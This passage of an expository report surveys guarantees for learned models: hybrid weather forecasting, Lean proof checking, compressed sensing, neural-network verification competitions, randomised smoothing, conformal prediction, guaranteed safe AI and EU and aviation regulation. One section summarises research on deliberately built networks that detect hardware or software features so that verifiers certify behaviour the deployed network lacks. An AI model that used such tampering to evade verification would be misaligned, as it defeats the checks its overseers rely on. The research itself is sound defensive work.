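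A learned model can also steer a physics-based one. Canadian researchers pulled the large-scale winds and temperatures of the physics-based GEM model towards GraphCast's forecast, a technique called nudging. If GEM is 2 °C colder than GraphCast over a wide area, nudging with a ten-hour timescale warms GEM's air by 0.2 °C per hour at first. GEM's own equations still produce the fine detail. According to Messori and colleagues, nudging improved the forecasts and kept this detail and a full set of physically consistent quantities. Steering a Chinese physics-based model with FuXi combined FuXi's better storm tracks with the physics-based model's better storm intensities.

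The largest gain in lead time that Messori and colleagues describe was for the July 2023 floods in North China. WRF, a regional physics-based model, takes the conditions at the edges of its region from another forecast. When researchers took these from Pangu-Weather, WRF usefully forecast where more than 400 mm of rain would fall up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when they used the American physics-based model GFS. They judged usefulness by the threat score, which is the number of hits (correct forecasts of heavy rain) divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms. This was one event, and a better large-scale forecast from any source might have had the same effect.

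Most of the other studies correct a finished forecast:

- During the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, learned corrections to HRES reduced errors in temperature by 48% and in wind speed by 29%.
- A U-Net reduced WRF's rainfall errors by 13 to 16%, which added more than a day of useful lead time.
- A learned correction of wind gusts reduced WRF's errors by 47%.

These percentages compare the corrected forecast with the raw one, so they include gains that a simple statistical correction might also achieve. ECMWF's 2025 real-time competition was a harder test. One system corrected forecasts from both ECMWF's physics-based model and its learned model, AIFS. It came first for every quantity and lead time, ahead of six forecasting centres and AIFS alone.

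These figures all measure accuracy and don't show that the combined systems are less sensitive to small errors in the starting state. Messori and colleagues caution that hybrid forecasts can still lose skill in extreme or unusual conditions. A physics-based model that follows a learned one may also reproduce the learned model's mistakes.

### Proposing and checking

Some designs use knowledge to check a network's answer rather than to guide how the network finds it. For example, a network can propose a proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and Lean's small checking program then tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. ByteDance's Seed-Prover (2025) uses Lean's error messages to revise its attempts. Together with a separate program for geometry, it proved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

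The network is still unstable with the checker, so a harmless rewording of a problem could make it miss a proof it would otherwise have found. The error is then a missing proof instead of a false one, which is usually much less harmful.

Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so by convention subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0, and the equation x − 5 = 0 has six solutions, 0 to 5. Someone who translates a problem without allowing for this can get a valid proof of a different claim. A careless translation can also contain contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. A person has to read the formal statement and check that the proof hasn't introduced axioms of its own.

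Few problems have such a complete test for a right answer. The rules of Go allow a program to reject illegal moves but not weak ones, so they didn't protect KataGo from encirclement. In MRI, comparing an image with the measurements exposes some errors, but it can't detect a false tumour in the null space. Checking individual answers also doesn't prove anything about the network itself, because such a proof would have to cover inputs that nobody has tried.

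## What can be guaranteed, and under which assumptions

Guarantees for knowledge-based systems depend mostly on how well the problem model describes the world. Before anything can be guaranteed about a learned model, someone has to specify what it should do.

### Sparse recovery and the software that performs it

Compressed sensing offers one of the clearest stability guarantees for image reconstruction. The version in Foucart and Rauhut's textbook, *A Mathematical Introduction to Compressive Sensing* (2013), requires the robust null space property. This means that there are constants ρ < 1 and τ such that, for every vector v and every choice of s pixels,

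‖v_chosen‖ ≤ (ρ/√s) · ‖v_other‖₁ + τ‖Av‖.

Here v_chosen and v_other are the parts of v at the chosen pixels and at all the others, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. In words, a change concentrated on a few pixels must have a visible effect on the measurements. Now take all the images that fit the measurements to within the noise limit η, and pick the one with the smallest sum of absolute pixel values. Its error is at most

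[2(1 + ρ)²/(1 − ρ)] · r/√s + [2(3 + ρ)τ/(1 − ρ)] · η,

where r is the sum of the absolute values of all but the s largest pixels in the true image.

The scanner that records two differences between three neighbouring pixels has this property for s = 1, with ρ = 0.5 and τ = 1.12. The limit on the error is then about 9r + 16η. For the object (5, 0, 0), r is zero, so noise of 0.01 causes an error of at most 0.16. For (5, 5, 0), r is 5, and the theorem still holds, but its limit of 45 is useless because it is several times the size of the object.

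The constants also grow quickly as ρ approaches 1. With ρ = 0.9 and the same τ, the factor on the noise rises from 16 to 87. Finding ρ for a real scanner is hard. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved in 2014 that no fast general method for checking such conditions exists unless P = NP. Theorists instead prove that suitable random measurements satisfy them with high probability.

The theorem concerns the exact minimiser, which software still has to compute. In *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (2021), Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić study this step for linear programming and sparse regularisation when the computer can read its inputs only approximately. In the earlier problem of minimising |z₁| + |z₂| subject to a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ = 1, with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1.000000001, the correct answer is almost exactly (0, 1), but (1, 0) gives a sum only a billionth larger. A standard solver that stops within a millionth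 of the smallest sum can therefore return (1, 0) and report success, although (1, 0) is about 1.4 away from the correct answer. This can happen even when the problem counts as well-conditioned.

Bastounis and colleagues also study the "exit flag" with which a program reports whether its answer is right. They prove that for some problems no algorithm can set this flag reliably, even when given an approximate solution. The robust null space property limits the damage to an image, because under it any image that fits the measurements and has nearly the smallest sum is nearly as accurate as the minimiser.

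### Optimal control without a safety margin

Control engineers design systems that measure a machine and correct it when it drifts. They call a system stable if disturbances die away instead of growing. *LQG control* (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) assumes linear equations of motion and random noise of a known strength, and derives the controller with the lowest average penalty for deviation and control effort. If the equations are exact, the theory guarantees that the machine and its controller are stable together.

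Engineers also want a margin, meaning an amount by which the equations can be wrong before the system becomes unstable. A controller that measures the machine's full state stays stable even if its actuator is half as strong as the model assumes, or any number of times stronger. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that an LQG controller, which has to estimate the state from noisy sensors, has no guaranteed margin.

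Doyle's counterexample has two state variables. The designer chooses q, the penalty for drifting relative to the cost of control, and w, the strength of the disturbances relative to the sensor noise. The optimal design then contains two gains, f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + w). If the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes, stability requires, among other things, that

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0.

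With q = w = 60, both gains are 10, so m must be below 1.01. An actuator just over 1% too strong makes small disturbances grow without limit. Larger values of q and w reduce this margin towards zero. The controller is a knowledge-based system with the right equations and one slightly wrong constant. Later robust control methods include a set of possible model errors in the design problem and guarantee stability for every error in that set.

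### Proving a property of a network

For a learned model, *verification* means proving that the outputs satisfy a stated condition for every input in a region. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate the task with a tiny network whose output always equals its input. It has one input x and two hidden neurons:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds x by more than 0.1 for x between −1 and 1. A person can see that y always equals x, but a program needs a procedure that also works for networks with thousands of neurons.

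The simplest procedure, interval arithmetic, passes ranges through the network. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 1, and y − x could be as large as 2. The calculation does not account for the fact that both neurons depend on the same x.

*Bound propagation* with straight lines keeps this dependence. Over the whole range, the first neuron's output stays below the line (x + 1)/2, and the second neuron's stays above the line −αx for any α between 0 and 1. Subtracting gives

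y − x ≤ ½ + (α − ½)x.

The program can choose α. If α is 0, the limit is 1. The best available limit is 0.5, when α is also 0.5, but this is still too weak.

*Branch and bound* then splits the problem into cases according to whether a neuron is active. If x is at least zero, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0. If x is below zero, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x. In both cases y equals x exactly, which completes the proof.

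| Procedure | Proved upper limit on y − x |
| --- | --- |
| Ranges only | 2 |
| Straight lines, α = 0 | 1 |
| Straight lines, α = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Straight lines after one split | 0 |

Deciding the state of one neuron also determined the state of the other. Katz and colleagues often saw this in larger networks, where splitting on about a tenth of the neurons could determine the states of the rest. In the worst case, though, n neurons require 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

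Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties is *NP-complete*, which puts it among a large group of problems for which decades of research have found no method that is always fast. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems that illustrate how verification is connected to another problem in this group, deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Each test problem starts from a formula and turns every true-or-false variable into a network input between 0 and 1. Half of the network computes whether the formula is true, and the other half outputs a warning for any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes the formula true without a warning exists only if the formula can be true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every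 such formula, which no known method is.

### Collision avoidance for drones

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its original rules filled a 2-gigabyte lookup table. Developers trained 45 small networks, with 300 neurons each, to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

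Because the inputs have physical meanings, engineers could write conditions that go beyond stability. Katz and colleagues proved for 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in specified situations where an intruder is directly ahead. The program proved another condition, which covers a distant and much slower intruder, for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computation. It ran out of time on the other four.

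The search also found an error in one network. When the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or indicate that the conflict is over. For at least one input it did neither, contrary to the lookup table. Signs of this discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Verification has become much faster since then. The original ACAS Xu questions each took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, each question had a limit of 116 seconds. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines tuned straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. According to Ladner and colleagues, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The participants help choose the test problems,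 so this isn't a success rate for networks in general.

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the same network as the largest a year earlier. The 18 questions about it range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and an answer to the easiest would reveal little about the hardest. Another set covers two vision transformers, image classifiers that use the type of network behind language models. Because such networks are hard to verify, the proposers kept these two below 80,000 parameters each, while large language models have billions or more.

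### The accuracy that proofs can support

For image classifiers, *certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. Training can make this proof easier by penalising the worst case that the bounds allow, whereas adversarial training penalises the worst case that an attack finds. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained in this way and describes as state of the art. The table shows the standard-width versions.

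| Pictures and permitted change per value | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The second row uses the same bound as the RobustBench track on which a 2023 network reached 93.27% accuracy on clean pictures and 71.07% under attack. Requiring proof therefore lowers clean accuracy by about 36 points and halves accuracy under attack. However, a stronger attack within the bound could lower the 71.07%, but not the 35.49%, which is proven for every such attack.

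### Smoothing with random noise

*Randomised smoothing* avoids analysing the network's neurons. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The program adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. If the probability of that label is at least p, and p is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

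R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of the classes, a flat border. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the border is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the picture. Any smaller shift leaves more than half of the copies on that side. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other border with the same p lies closer to the picture.

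This method works for a network of any size because the program only has to run the network. But the program estimates p from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9 for σ = 0.5. The guarantee also covers only the averaged classifier, which is slow to run, and the original network may be as fragile as before.

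On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% by removing most of the noise with a diffusion model before classification. This radius is small. Even a change of length 0.64, spread equally over a picture's 150,528 values, alters each value by less than half a brightness step.

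### Prediction sets that are right 90% of the time

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a guarantee about correctness instead of stability. It has the model return a set of possible answers large enough to contain the true answer with a chosen probability.

Suppose a hospital has a trained classifier and 99 further scans with known diagnoses. For each scan, it records a score that is high when the classifier gave the true diagnosis a low probability. It then finds the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. For a new patient, it reports every diagnosis whose score is no higher than that value. The score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least a 90% probability that it is among the lowest 90 and that the reported set includes the true diagnosis.

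The argument requires no assumption about the classifier, although a bad one produces long lists of diagnoses. It does require *exchangeable* data, meaning that every ordering of the 100 patients is equally probable. A new scanner, a different mix of patients, or an attacker who picks the input breaks this assumption. Statisticians have extended the method to some shifts in the data, but using those extensions requires knowing or estimating how much more common each sort of patient has become.

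The 90% is also an average over all patients. If nine in ten patients are healthy, a method that covers 95% of the healthy ones and only 45% of those with tumours still meets the guarantee. Two tools in the 2026 competition use conformal methods on networks too large for exact proofs, and Ladner and colleagues note that these results are only probabilistic.

### Who writes the specification

The ACAS Xu engineers had a lookup table to compare the networks with, so they knew most of what the networks should do. Even so, they were wrong to require that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score for a distant, slow intruder. 35 networks violated this condition, and the engineers later decided that this was acceptable because the networks are designed to favour their previous advice.

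There is no such table for photographs, so researchers instead use the rule that small changes shouldn't alter the label. This rule covers only pictures that someone has supplied and small changes to them. It doesn't require the label to be right, so a network that labels every picture "cat" satisfies it.

The set of permitted changes, known as a *norm ball*, also doesn't match real threats well. Few attackers are limited to eight brightness steps per value, and rain, glare or a tilted camera can change many values by far more while leaving the content intact. Defenders of the norm ball usually argue that a network which fails inside such a small region can't be trusted outside it. That makes robustness within the norm ball a reasonable minimum requirement, but meeting it doesn't establish safety against any particular threat.

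Several of the competition's test problems are meant to describe realistic changes, and they show how hard this is. One uses a detailed 3D map of rooms to calculate what a camera would see after a small movement. This models a real problem, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks that a classifier reads them all correctly. The proof then covers the images the generating network can produce, so part of the specification is a learned model. A third converts sentences into lists of numbers and draws a box around the rewordings of each sentence. The box can contain points that correspond to no sentence and leave out rewordings that nobody thought of.

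### The verified network and the one in use

Most verifiers assume that networks compute with exact real numbers. Deployed networks round every result, so the order of additions can change the answer. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts before adding. Graphics processors may change the order from one run to the next.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that bounds that are correct for a network computed in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network. They also built networks that change their behaviour when they detect certain features of the hardware or software. All the verifiers they tested certified behaviour that the deployed networks didn't have. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would still be analysing a different network from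 the deployed one. One possible remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit.

These networks were sabotaged. In a network that hasn't been tampered with, rounding errors are normally tiny, and they matter only where the proof holds by a very small margin. Such cases do come up in practice, so the competition's organisers rerun each claimed counterexample on a reference system. If the output misses the condition by at most 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

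Verifiers also have bugs, like other software. Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such result from the winner. The competition includes problems with hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. In the long term, its organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean does for mathematics.

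### Proofs after the data change

A certified accuracy of 66% applies to the CIFAR-10 test pictures and can be generalised statistically only to pictures from the same population. A certificate for a single picture depends less on the population, because a program can compute it when the picture arrives, and the proof then holds even if the camera is new. A system could hand over to a person whenever the proof fails. However, the certificate shows only that the label is constant within the certified radius. A network that has learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them could label a husky in the snow as a wolf with a large certified radius.

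A guarantee of correct answers under distribution shift must specify which shifts can occur and what stays the same. For example, a formula for the fall of a ball that works from 10 m also works from 100 m because gravity is the same at both heights. Without such an assumption, correct answers on the old data are compatible with any answers on the new data.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to make such assumptions explicit for advanced AI. Developers would combine a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a proved upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI itself can be an opaque network.

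A car driving towards a wall illustrates the idea. Let d be the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed in metres per second, and suppose that the world model says the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The car can stop in time if

d − v²/16 ≥ 0.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 m to stop if its brakes slow it by 8 m/s². Suppose an AI drives the car towards a wall and may choose any action that leaves enough distance to stop, but must brake when no other action does. The car then never hits the wall, however the AI chooses its actions. But if the road is wet and the brakes manage only 5 m/s², stopping takes 40 m. A car 30 m from the wall is then safe according to the proof, but hits the wall at 10 metres per second even if it brakes immediately.

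Critics mainly target this gap between model and world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that nobody can build sufficiently accurate models of the threats people worry about most, such as the effect of a new DNA sequence on the human body. Supporters can reply that a world model may be cautious instead of exact. A model in which braking is at least 5 covers both dry and wet roads, though the car has to drive more slowly. This works if someone knows a safe lower limit, which is plausible for brakes but much less so for biology or for people's reactions to persuasion.

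Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme of this kind. Tools can already prove this type of claim on a small scale. One set of problems in the 2026 competition combines a neural network that marks states as safe with the equations of motion and the control policy. For every state marked safe in a bounded region, the verifier must prove that the state is within the safety limits and that the system never moves from it to a state not marked safe. These systems have two to six state variables. Kaulen and colleagues describe another set, in which a small network trained to imitate a drone's motion replaces the drone's equations. This makes the proof easier, but the proof applies to the network rather than to the equations it replaces.

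The proposal's supporters also expect AI to do much of the laborious work of verification, and the competition offers some evidence for this. The runner-up, vibecheck, scored 97% of the winner's points in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming assistant. AI help of this kind could make provers easier to build, but it doesn't provide the world model.

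### What regulators accept in place of proof

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (Article 15), but it does not require a mathematical guarantee. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and developers must take suitable measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that Article 15 gives no metrics or thresholds.

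These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the details. Tamponi and colleagues found that, at the time of their study, the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which gives an overview of methods for assessing neural networks. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system in this report could do. A further part, with tests and metrics, was still in preparation and also covered only neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues propose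 general standards to define the vocabulary, and separate standards for each field to state what has to remain stable and against which disturbances. A car maker would then have to consider deliberate attacks, which may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

Aviation regulators concentrate on how a system was developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach *learning assurance*. Conventional aircraft software follows a V-shaped process, in which engineers break requirements down into code and then test from the individual parts up to the whole system. Learning assurance turns the V into a W by adding steps for machine learning. Engineers specify the conditions in which the system will operate, collect data that cover those conditions, train the model and verify the result. They then convert the model into the form that will run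 on the aircraft and verify it again.

EASA commissioned the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) to study how developers could carry out these steps. It identifies more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, but none of the methods it tested could isolate even a few of them, and all still need expert interpretation. The study also warns about mathematical limits on a model's error with new data, because some of the quantities used to calculate them improve as the model's actual performance worsens.

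The MLEAP Consortium used three applications as test cases. For ACAS Xu, the aim is a network that reproduces the entire lookup table, and engineers can check this entry by entry. The other two systems transcribe air traffic controllers' speech and find damage on aircraft in photographs. Nobody has a table of correct answers for every possible recording or photograph, so the targets are statistical, with a word error rate of 10% for transcription and an accuracy of 95% for damage detection.
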